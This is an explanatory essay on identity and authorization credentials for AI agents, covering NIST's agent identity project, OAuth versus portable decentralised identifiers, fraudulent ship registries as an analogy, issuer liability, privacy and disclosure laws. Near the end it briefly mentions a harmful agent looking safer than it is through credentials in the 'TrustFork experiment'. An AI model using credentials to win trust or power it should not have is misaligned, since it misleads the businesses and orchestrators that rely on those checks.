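In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) made an early case for identifying AI systems to the people and businesses that deal with them. They proposed giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. They compared these to aircraft IDs, which identify a particular Boeing 747 and can lead to information about others of the same type. They thought IDs were most justified for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

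*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) listed questions that this idea left open, including when an ID should link to the user, whether IDs need a registry, how to avoid the known problems of web certificate issuers, and how to stop attackers from using IDs to target particular agents and their users.

The credentials now in use mostly identify a company or one of its agents, rather than a single running instance of an agent. OpenAI's browsing agent signs its requests as OpenAI's, and an AGNTCY badge covers an agent that a company has registered. If one session out of thousands goes wrong, an outsider can tell which company to complain to but needs that company's logs to find the session.

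Microsoft has used open standards to build its own identity layer for agents. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, company platforms and security products increasingly issue their own agent identifiers, each in its own format. A good record under one platform's identifier may therefore be of no use to an agent on another platform.

### NIST's agent identity project

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the subject in February 2026 through its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, which builds example systems from commercial products. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. The project would cover telling agents apart from people, controlling and delegating agents' access,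 logging what they do, and tracking where their data came from.

The table lists the standards under consideration.

| Standard | What it could do for an agent |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connect it to tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Give it limited access to a user's account without the user's password |
| OpenID Connect | Pass on proof of who logged in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Identify the running program |
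| SCIM | Create, update and remove its accounts across several systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decide what it may do from rules about users, data and policies |

The paper suggested three uses for agents, all inside organisations: helping staff with everyday work such as calendars and policy documents, analysing security information, and developing and deploying software. It left agents from untrusted outside sources to possible later work, so the first stage would not cover an orchestrator that interacts with a stranger's agent on the internet. The paper did ask readers how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

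Comments on the paper closed on 2 April, and NIST received more than 600 formal responses. That figure comes from *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November by one of the paper's four authors.

On 27 August, NIST published *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on the comments. It criticised the habit of giving agents a person's own password, because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent acted. It recommended giving each agent its own identifier and short-lived credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, which apply to software in general. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Harold Booth and three colleagues, followed on 27 October.

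The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" (Super Intelligence) instead of "AI". The centre has released a summary of the comments and accepts feedback continuously, but it has not yet released a draft project description. The concept paper names a practice guide as the final product, so NIST would advise organisations rather than issue credentials to agents itself.

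### Company logins or open networks

Some commenters wanted NIST to build on the systems that companies already use for logins. Pindrop, a security company, strongly supported applying OAuth, SPIFFE and the other listed standards to agents. *Back to the Future* agrees, calling existing standards the foundation for future agent protocols. An employer controls both its agents and most of the systems they use, so it can create, limit and delete their accounts.

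This works less well with strangers. NIST acknowledges in the post that a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if the two share a password. Work on tying an agent's credentials to a consumer's identity is still at an early stage.

astral100's comment urged NIST to include open networks from the start. The comment names Astral, an AI agent, as its primary author. It describes more than 40 autonomous agents on the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky, where no employer manages the accounts. Each agent has a decentralised identifier that it keeps if it moves to another hosting service.

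Agents on this network can also use a community format to state who runs them. The agent publishes a record that gives its operator, purpose and level of human supervision, and the operator publishes a matching record. Outsiders are supposed to believe the claim only if the two records agree, and either side can withdraw it by deleting its record. This stops an agent from naming an operator unconnected to it. But a fraudster who controls both accounts can easily make the records match, and the operator's account may not lead to a real person.

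SpruceID, which sells digital credential software, took a position between the two. It argued that each agent should have a lasting identity, bound to an organisation and traceable to a legally responsible person, and separate permissions that expire when a task ends. These permissions would be signed credentials that the agent could show to other organisations. SpruceID said the usual OAuth arrangement, in which a person approves each interaction, would be hard to scale. NIST's post also warns about too many approvals, because people who see constant requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, but it points to newer additions to OAuth as a way to make permissions more precise.

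The disagreement is partly about which problem to solve first. astral100 accepts that an agent could use OAuth at work and a decentralised identifier elsewhere. The dispute between OAuth and portable credentials is more technical, and SpruceID suggested settling it by having the NCCoE build both and compare their security, scalability and running costs. The results would be more useful than further comments from companies that sell one of the two.

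In a comment on NIST's post, a reader from the company Hushmesh raised a harder problem. An agent depends on its owner's computers, staff and key management, so another company that relies on the agent is relying on all of these too. A login standard can carry the agent's identity to the other company, but it does not show that company how well the agent's owner is run.

### Fraudulent ship registries

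Ship registration shows how credential issuers can fail. By issuing a certificate of registration, a state declares that a ship may fly its flag. The state is then supposed to inspect the ship and enforce safety rules. Some states hire private companies to run their registers, so a foreign port or insurer has to know whether the state authorised the office that issued the certificate.

In 2019 the International Maritime Organization's assembly adopted resolution A.1142(31), *Measures to prevent the fraudulent registration and fraudulent registries of ships*. The title covers both ships that obtain registration papers without the state's approval and entire registries that operate without the state's authority. A shipowner might pay a fraudulent registry for papers in good faith.

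The five false flags that UKMTO recorded near the Strait of Hormuz in August 2026 may have come from such registries, or the ships may have claimed a country without going through any registry.

Digital signatures would expose forged ship papers only if ports knew which key belonged to each state's registry. A fake registry could also sign its certificates, and they would pass the check at any port that had mistakenly trusted its key. Agent credentials would likewise need a list, kept by someone other than the issuers, of who may issue which credentials and on whose behalf.

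### Giving issuers a reason to be careful

An issuer that collects fees from applicants can profit from careless checks if somebody else bears the losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proper check costs $60 and would catch the one applicant in 100 who makes a false claim. If the issuer skips the check, there is a 50 percent chance that the resulting harm leads back to it, in which case it pays $10,000. Its expected loss per applicant is:

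0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $50

Skipping the check saves $10. If audits raised the chance of tracing the harm to 90 percent, the expected loss would be $90, and checking would be cheaper. Raising the compensation to $20,000 would have a similar effect.

The EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, already applies liability and audits to companies that issue certificates for signatures and websites. Issuers are liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by breaking its rules. Those in the top class, called "qualified", have to prove that they were not at fault, and must be audited at least every two years. The regulation, which predates today's AI agents, could help a customer who relied on a certificate that named the wrong company, but it does not make an issuer liable for an agent's bad translations.

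The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed insurance as another source of pressure. An agent would need a certificate of safe behaviour before acting in sensitive settings, and insurers would take the certificate into account. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to find out which certifiers are careless, but it would need accident data to do so.

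Issuers can also lose their business if relying parties stop accepting their credentials. In 2011 a hacker broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created false certificates for Google and other websites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. But its honest customers, including Dutch government websites, had to replace their certificates in a hurry. Rejecting all of a larger issuer's credentials would cut off more honest agents, so relying parties may hesitate to punish a very large one.

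An issuer needs to know whom to contact before revoking an agent's credential. *AI Identity* cites a recommendation that every identity have a named owner and an entry in an authoritative registry. Without a named owner, a credential could remain valid long after the person who requested it has left the company.

### Privacy, gatekeepers and small developers

Identity requirements could take away privacy that agents might otherwise provide. *Private Again* (2026), a law article, describes an agent that browses, pays and receives goods without revealing its user. A shop that does not know the customer's identity cannot discriminate by race or sex. The article adds that this anonymity can also remove the evidence a victim would need to prove discrimination.

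One reply is to identify the agent to the shop without naming the user. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents doing economically significant business register through a legal entity called an A-corp. The shop would see the A-corp's credential, and investigators could find the person behind it if they needed to. People who shopped for themselves would face no new checks. The proposal would protect users' identities from shops, but whoever holds the records linking agents to people could still misuse them.

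*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) addresses that danger in a design for a national system in China. Two government agencies would each hold part of the information, so neither could identify an agent's user on its own, and businesses could not identify the user at all. The paper acknowledges that this protection fails completely if the state compels both agencies to cooperate. The system would also rely on biometric registration and would not notify people when the authorities traced them. The paper concludes that the design is defensible only where the tracing authority is credibly constrained. Users' privacy would therefore depend more on the country's institutions than on the system's cryptography.

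A few issuers could also end up deciding which agents may do business. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a single global registry signs every agent's identity card, which also caps what the agent may ever be allowed to do. This gives relying agents one place to check, but a developer the registry refused could not get a card elsewhere. A common credential format with several issuers would reduce that power. The AT Protocol already has a similar system for reputation, in which independent services label accounts and users choose which services to follow. But relying agents may still settle on two or three well-known issuers because assessing dozens takes effort.

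Small developers could also struggle to pay for credentials. If businesses accepted only agents that had passed an expensive audit, a student's agent might be shut out however well it worked. The web largely solved this problem for domain certificates through Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues them for free after automatically checking that the applicant controls the domain. It can do this for free because the check is so limited, and a fraudster who owns a domain can pass it too. A reasonable compromise is to require little proof when an agent looks up a train time and more when it handles money, so that most small developers never need the costly credential.

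Credentials can also make a harmful agent look safer than it is, as proof of the subagents' model names may have done in the TrustFork experiment. Issuers can state narrowly what they checked, but the relying agent's software must not treat the credential as proof of anything more. For example, a credential that proves a company's name should identify whom to sue, but an orchestrator should not give the agent more power to do damage because of it.

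### When an agent has to identify itself

Existing disclosure laws mainly protect people. The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to be designed so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. California forbids using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote. Neither law covers what one agent tells another, and an agent could comply with both by saying "I am an AI", without naming its operator or proving anything.

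Official systems for identifying agents are also unfinished or optional. In China, tying an agent to a verified person is voluntary under current law, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. In the United States, Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, called in August 2026 for a common identity system for agents, people and devices. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) likens such an identity to a birth certificate. Cossa said the government had no unified system across its agencies, and he planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

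*How to Count AIs* proposes a general duty for agents to present credentials when they carry out significant transactions, and for businesses to check them, much as banks check their customers' identities. The duty to check matters because an agent has little reason to carry a credential that nobody asks to see. For now, most such requirements come from contracts and the rules of individual platforms, so a business that wants proof of who runs an agent has to ask for it and be willing to turn the agent away if it doesn't provide any.
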